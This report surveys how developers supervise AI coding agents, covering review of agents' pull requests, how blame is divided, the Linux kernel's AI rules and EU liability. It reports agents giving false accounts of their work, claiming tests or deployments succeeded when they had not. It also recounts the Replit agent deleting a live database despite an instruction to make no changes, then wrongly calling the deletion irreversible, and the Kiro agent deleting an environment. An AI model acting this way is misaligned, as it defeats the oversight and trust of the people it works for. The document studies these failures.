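Developers objected less often to agents that run in a terminal than to agents in an editor (0.05 objections per turn compared with 0.13). But when terminal agents caused damage, it reached systems outside the project in about 8% of cases, compared with 2% for editor agents. This fits the trade-off prediction, because people tend to delegate larger tasks to terminal agents. However, the two groups also used different agents for different work, and fewer objections could mean either that the agents made fewer mistakes or that developers paid less attention.

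Inaccurate self-reports are a particular problem for developers who have moved from approving each step to monitoring, because the agent's report is often what they monitor. An agent might say that a test or deployment succeeded, and the developer might then discover that it had not. Tang and colleagues found that objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but that a growing share of them were about misreporting. Misreporting may still have become rarer. For example, if objections fell from 10 to 5 per 100 turns while the share about misreporting rose from 20% to 30%, objections about misreporting would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 turns. The growing share may also partly reflect the spread of terminal agents, which draw more complaints of this kind. When terminal and editor sessions were analyzed separately, neither showed a statistically significant increase in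 the share.

### How much of the output people keep

Developers can change their minds after accepting a suggestion. *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development* (Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 developers and observed 10. The developers often revised their decisions about which suggestions to trust, and kept only 52% of the original suggestions. Counting only first acceptances in a log would therefore give almost twice as many useful suggestions as there were.

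The 52% measures reliance, not trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues point out in *On the need to rethink trust in AI assistants for software development* (2026) that software engineering articles often use the word "trust" informally and seldom define it.

In the SWE-chat sessions, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, up from 44.3% in the version of the dataset released five months earlier. Developers deleted most of the rest. The increase may reflect better agents, but the number of repositories had also more than tripled.

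Developers can keep more of an agent's code even when it has more security problems. In sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the committed code, developers kept 65% of its output, and a security scanner flagged 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines. In sessions where developers wrote some of the code themselves, those figures were 56% and 0.15. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the higher retention could reflect less scrutiny. Complacency would produce both differences, but people may also leave the writing to an agent mainly in projects where security matters less.

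For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Zhou, Saghi and colleagues watched 14 developers work for an hour each and recorded 2,013 actions. They linked 56.4% of the actions that involved a language model to a cognitive bias, compared with about 44% of the others. One of their categories, "suggester preference", includes automation bias. For instance, a developer who didn't want to deal with HTML pasted in a whole program from ChatGPT without reading it. When it failed, the developer did the same with another assistant until a version ran without errors.

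Developers later undid or discarded 29.8% of the biased actions involving a language model and about 29% of the unbiased ones, though we would expect a larger difference if these biases led to bad decisions. For suggester preference, the figure was only 21.5%. Perhaps those suggestions were good, or perhaps nobody found the mistakes within the hour. The researchers inferred bias from what people did and said, so an action could count as biased even if the resulting code was correct.

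Their sessions also include a small example of disuse. After ChatGPT gave one developer a wrong answer about a bug, the developer dismissed a later, correct answer because it seemed to repeat the earlier one.

### Who merges and reviews agents' pull requests

Projects appear to merge agents' work more or less often than people's, depending on the comparison. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests for code that sets up servers and similar systems. Projects merged 78.9% of those from people, 76.3% of those from agents that disclosed their involvement, and 87.4% of those from agents that did not. Within the same repository, however, the merge rate was about 10 percentage points lower for disclosed agents than for people, and 4 points lower for undisclosed agents. Undisclosed agents probably submit much of their work to projects that merge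 nearly everything.

Reviewers may be harder on work they know came from an agent, or agents that disclose their involvement may write worse code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a project that merged a deletion under a human author's name, while the same deletion stalled when a bot account proposed it. Across the performance fixes in that study, someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' requests and 53% of people's. Projects then merged about 95% of the approved requests in both groups, so agents fared worse at the approval step. When a bot account submitted the request, acceptance rose with the project's record of working with that agent. That could reflect growing complacency or well-calibrated trust, and we can't tell which from a merge rate. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which manually inspected 717 requests from agents, also warns that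 merge rates reflect a project's way of working as well as an agent's ability.

In many projects, people seem not to review agents' pull requests. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest, and people alone reviewed 10%. Overall, a person helped review about 16% of all the requests.

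The difference nearly disappears in repositories that received requests from both agents and people, where a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. The reviewers' comments differed much more. About 26% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's requests. Most of the other comments fall into a category that includes detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

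Reviews of agents' work have become more common, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The share of agents' requests without a review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's requests. In projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This resembles the checking rule, with reviewers focusing on changes that could do more harm. But leaving tests unreviewed may be risky, because an agent's tests can share the mistakes in its code.

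Speed is also an unclear sign of care. The same study found that projects merged agents' requests faster than people's in every month it covered, but an analysis cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. Several quick rounds could be more thorough than one slow round, or the agent may just have needed more attempts.

### Checks and explanations outside the logs

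Anthropic notes that people may review an agent's work somewhere the company can't see. A developer who starts every session with the prompts off would look careless in Claude Code's figures, even if they later read the whole change on GitHub. On GitHub, approving a pull request after an hour of reading can leave the same record as approving it without opening a file. SWE-chat omits sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent wrote, because the logs are published only with committed work. The public datasets also omit companies' private code, which includes most billing systems.

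As auto mode becomes the default in most Claude apps, a model will make many of the choices covered by the approval figures, so logs will also contain fewer human decisions.

A log also can't show whether anyone could explain the code a month later. Researchers would have to ask the person who merged it. The tool that recorded the SWE-chat sessions could help that person answer, because it links each commit to the conversation that produced it. Ten days after the refund change, the developer could look up the agent's reason for using the list price, if it gave one, and see that nobody had mentioned discounts. But the developer would then be giving the finance department the agent's explanation, and might be reading it for the first time.

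## Who is held responsible when AI-written code fails

Most developers accept that they should answer for an agent's mistakes, but other people often decide who takes the blame. Nyilasy and colleagues studied how people decide this in four online experiments with 1,801 participants. Participants read about two members of a bank's lending team who had processed loan applications together. For some participants the two were both people, and for others they were a person and an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but the story did not say which of the two had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility with a slider, where 100 meant that it all belonged to the person.

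| Whom participants judged, and for what | Person's share with a human colleague | Person's share with an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves, for discrimination (first experiment) | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| Someone else, for falsifying clients' finances | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| Someone else, for a filing error | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| Themselves, for lending more than clients could repay | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
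| Someone else, for discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| Themselves, for discrimination (fourth experiment) | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

In every comparison, the person's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points larger with an AI partner. It made no detectable difference whether the mistake was falsified finances or a filing error that made another team work some overtime.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each team member seems to choose what to do. People see an AI as working within limits that others set, so the human partner looks like the one who could have questioned or overridden the decision. In the second experiment, participants who saw the person as more autonomous than the AI also held the person more responsible. Having an AI partner raised the person's share of responsibility by 12 points, and perceived autonomy accounted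 for about 5 of them. However, the researchers did not vary how much freedom the AI had. Participants also rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen their autonomy ratings to fit.

Two other explanations had less support. Participants thought the AI had much less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility. A threat to their self-worth from working with an AI also did not seem to explain why they took on blame.

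### A teammate compared with what?

These results go against the fear that an AI teammate dilutes responsibility, but only in comparison with a human teammate. The practitioners who worried about AI teammates were comparing them with tools, and the experiments had no group whose AI was presented as a tool. The AI still received between 35 and 52 points of the responsibility. If people would give a tool only 20, then a person working with an AI "teammate" would keep less responsibility than one using a tool, though more than one working with a human colleague. The managers studied by Wiles and colleagues fit this pattern. Those whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts took less of the accountability themselves when the AI was an "employee" instead of a tool.

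The slider also had only two ends, so participants could not blame the bank's managers, the company that sold the AI or whoever decided to pair a person with it. In the refund case, the finance department might reasonably put most of the blame on a manager who demanded thirty merged changes a week, and the experiment could not have recorded that.

Participants varied more in how they divided responsibility when one partner was an AI. When two people had falsified clients' finances, most answers were fairly close to an even split, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. When a person had done so with an AI, the standard deviation was 22.7 points. A developer therefore can't assume that any particular colleague would divide responsibility as the average participant did.

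The participants were also only imagining a bank, so they didn't risk a job by accepting ten more points of blame on a slider. None of the stories involved software. A real investigation would usually produce evidence of who did what, such as the agent's log or the reviewer's comments, and that evidence could easily matter more than whether the partner was human.

If perceived autonomy drives blame, the effect should shrink as agents gain authority. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest it might reverse for an AI with broad delegated powers. The authority prediction implies something similar, but the loan stories can't test that prediction because they omit who decided what.

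### When people blame the machine

Nyilasy and colleagues cite other studies in which people readily blamed an algorithm after an error, or blamed an AI more than a human for the same error. They argue that in most of those studies a person or a machine acted alone, whereas in their own the two shared a task. Someone who reads that a chatbot insulted a customer has nobody else in the story to blame, but when a human shares the task, readers ask who was supposed to be in charge.

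People may also judge themselves more leniently than they judge others. The psychologists Dong and Bocian reported in 2024 that people attributed moral responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. The fourth loan experiment partly supports this finding. Participants gave the AI 44 points when they imagined themselves on the team and 36 when they read about a stranger called Jo. But they were about as lenient with themselves when the partner was human, so their leniency had little to do with AI. The results still suggest that the developer and the finance department may sincerely disagree about the refund error, because only the developer is judging their own conduct.

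### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had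 also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters and directed workers to test valves in a way that cut corners to save money.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One pilot wrongly pulled the nose up during a stall, and the crash killed all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of that kind because of icing, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot enough time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed under those rules.

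American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this even though software now does most of the flying. A company rule that whoever merges the code answers for it assigns responsibility the same way.

Developers have more time than the Air France crew, who had four minutes and twenty seconds between the sensors freezing and the crash. A pull request can usually wait until the next day. If a developer had a free afternoon and didn't read the one line that sets the refund amount, they are not in a moral crumple zone, because they had control and chose not to use it. But a developer who has to merge forty files by five o'clock, and whose main evidence is the agent's report that the tests passed, is much more like the operators who were watching the wrong tank.

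One way to tell the cases apart is to ask how many competent people would have caught the defect with the same time and information. In the gym experiment, most programmers fixed the billing defect, but nearly all missed the one about class times. A company could fairly ask a developer why they missed the billing defect. Disciplining someone for missing the class-time defect would punish them for a mistake nearly everyone makes, and the next developer would probably make it too.

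Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish's explanation is that the technicians could not have known anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain, and that almost two years passed between the first overdose and the first publicity, by which time investigators had traced the fault.

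Like the Therac-25's faults, the refund error goes unnoticed at first. But once someone notices it, they can quickly find a developer's name, because the change history records who last changed each line. The usual command for looking this up is "git blame". The finance department may therefore learn the developer's name well before anyone works out that the company never wrote down what it meant by a refund.

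Supervising an agent is perhaps closest to another of Elish's cases, because the developer, like the safety driver in that case, has to watch a machine and step in when it goes wrong. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's original safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver may have been looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

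### A deleted database and a deleted environment

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building with it. The database included records on more than a thousand executives. Lemkin, who was posting about the experience, had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent then wrongly told him that the deletion was irreversible.

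Nobody had approved the deletion. Lemkin nominally had the authority to stop it, but the restriction was only a sentence in a conversation, and the software let the agent ignore it. On the older scale, Lemkin believed the agent was at level 5 when it was at level 7. Replit accepted the blame. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones so that an agent's experiments could not reach real data.

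Lemkin was the person closest to the failure but did not become a moral crumple zone, although some onlookers asked why anyone would give an agent access to a live database. It helped that Lemkin was a customer with a large audience and could show that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. An employee who had clicked "approve" on the same command would have had a much weaker defence, even after answering 39 other prompts that afternoon.

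Amazon responded differently to a failure involving its own agent. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that in December engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, a coding agent Amazon sells, change a system. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which interrupted service for 13 hours. Amazon publicly blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one region.

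Both accounts could be accurate. An agent can only delete an environment if somebody's permissions allow it, so the access controls were at fault. But "user error" doesn't explain why the agent deleted the environment, or who had given the user such broad access. Amazon also has a commercial interest in this explanation, because customers are more likely to buy an agent if its failures are the fault of its users. The explanation fits Elish's description of a technology that stays faultless while the people around it become the weak point. However, Amazon did not publicly name an engineer, and it began requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

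Replit's separation of databases works whether or not anyone is paying attention, while Amazon's review depends on the reviewer, who could approve the request without checking it.

In both cases an agent's action caused harm that was immediately visible. The refund function is different because someone merges a plausible mistake and nobody notices for days. Companies have little reason to publicise such failures, and they may not know whether an AI wrote the faulty line. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to who usually takes the blame for such defects.

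### Signing for code that an agent wrote

Open-source projects have to decide publicly what they will accept from strangers, so their rules are easier to study than those of companies. Some of the most detailed rules are those of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they grew out of a meeting of the kernel's maintainers in late 2025. The developer Sasha Levin had asked for a documented consensus, and the maintainers agreed on human accountability for every patch and disclosure of the tools used. They also agreed that purely machine-generated submissions were not welcome.

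Every contribution to the Linux kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit it. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document forbids AI agents from adding that line. The person who submits the code must add it, review all the AI-generated code, and take responsibility for the whole contribution.

A signature ensures that someone is named, but not that they can explain the code. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. A maintainer can ask for a fuller explanation to check that the contributor understands how the code works, or can reject the code without reviewing it in detail. This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the maintainer can question the contributor and refuse the code if the answers are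 poor. The maintainer can also do this before the code does any harm, whereas the finance department can ask questions only after the money is gone.

It is fairer to demand "full responsibility" from kernel contributors than from developers at many companies, because a kernel contributor who does not yet understand a patch can usually keep it for another month, while a developer with a quota may not be able to wait.

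LLVM, a project that produces widely used tools for building compilers, adopted similar principles in January 2026. Contributors may use AI, but they have to read and review its output before they ask anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about it. They should also label contributions that contain substantial AI-generated material. The policy bars agents from acting in the project's public spaces without a person's approval, so an agent may not open pull requests on its own.

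Some projects have instead banned AI-written code. Gentoo, a version of Linux, did so in April 2024, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. If contributors obey a ban, it avoids the question of who answers for an agent's code. Libreboot, which makes free start-up software for computers, also had a total ban, but Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reported on November 22 that the project had replaced it with a policy of reducing AI-generated contributions while allowing exceptions when necessary.

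### Why the kernel dropped its AI label

Sign-off concerns who answers for the code, while disclosing AI use can help reviewers decide how to check it. A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote a function might look harder for tidy, plausible mistakes. An earlier version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* therefore required contributions made with AI to carry an "Assisted-by" tag. *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) proposed deleting text that warned contributors that leaving out the tag might hinder acceptance of their work.

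The tag did not work well. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits to one version of the kernel carried it, and developers believed actual use of AI was far higher. Many contributors had not heard of the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. If AI had helped with 30% of the commits, for example, two-thirds of the AI-assisted commits would have been untagged, and they would have made up 22% of all untagged commits. A maintainer who gave extra scrutiny only to tagged commits would have missed them.

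Enforcement was hardly possible either. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), a discussion on the kernel's mailing list, one developer pointed out that contributors could deny using AI and nobody could prove otherwise, even when the signs were obvious. Disclosing AI use could also leave contributors worse off than saying nothing, because the kernel's guidelines allow maintainers to give tool-generated work a lower priority or reject it outright.

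By October 2026 Levin, who had pushed for the rules, was proposing to remove the tag. Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, objected that clear expectations are useful even if some people disregard them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that what matters is whether developers understand their code, and joked that a project worried about tools might as well ban compilers. By early November the Linux kernel rules no longer mentioned the tag but still included the requirements on human review and responsibility.

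Torvalds's argument is sound about responsibility, since a contributor who has to defend code needs to understand it, however they produced it. The compiler comparison is weaker because a compiler translates what the programmer wrote, and programmers rarely need to check its choices. An agent may fill in details the programmer left out, for example by writing code that refunds the list price.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, complains that without the tag nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI introduced a defect. It quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but would rather read about it in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, than in the permanent record of changes. Reviewers have the cover letter in front of them when they need it, but someone investigating a defect two years later has to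 search old mail for it. Even with the tag, that person could not have reliably told whether AI introduced the defect. Contributors who disclosed their use of AI may have been the more careful ones, in which case comparing tagged and untagged code would have made AI-written code look safer than it was.

### Who asks the questions

Contributors can only be accountable to someone who has time to question them, and the Linux kernel's maintainers are short of time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* describes a reviewer who gave up that work because there were too many low-quality AI patches and too few people to read them. A rule that makes contributors responsible for checking their own code doesn't relieve maintainers, who still have to find out whether the contributors checked it.

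The kernel's newer instructions for AI-assisted bug reports are meant to move some of this work back to the sender. For any nontrivial bug, the assistant must try to demonstrate that the bug is real. It must then write a fix, test it, and state plainly what it could not test. It must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself. A maintainer can verify a demonstration much faster than an unsupported claim, so a demonstration is probably more useful to them than another promise of responsibility. But the instructions, like the tag, depend on people and their agents following them.

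Replacing the human reviewer with an AI would save time but may remove part of what makes developers careful. In a 2025 study, Adam Alami and colleagues interviewed 16 software engineers about accountability in code review. The engineers said they felt accountable for the quality of their code because of personal standards, professional integrity, pride in their work and concern for their reputation. The researchers then observed groups in simulated reviews. When colleagues reviewed the code, responsibility for it shifted from the author to the group. This process broke down when an LLM reviewed the code, because the engineers did not see how anyone could be accountable to it.

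The study relied on what a small number of engineers said and did in staged sessions and did not count defects. Its account of reputation is plausible, though, and resembles what the students in Daryanto and colleagues' experiment said about a partner seeing their prompts. An AI reviewer may well find the discount error that a tired colleague would miss. But the developer has no reputation to lose with it, and if it finds nothing, the first person to ask about the code may be someone in the finance department. This would matter less in a company that regularly asked developers to explain a few of their merged changes to a colleague, regardless of who or what had reviewed them.

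### Liability under European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive requires member states to treat software as a product. For software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, makers can be liable for defects that kill or injure people, damage property or destroy personal data, even without proof that they were careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It also does not cover purely financial losses, so the company could not use it to recover the money it lost on the refunds.
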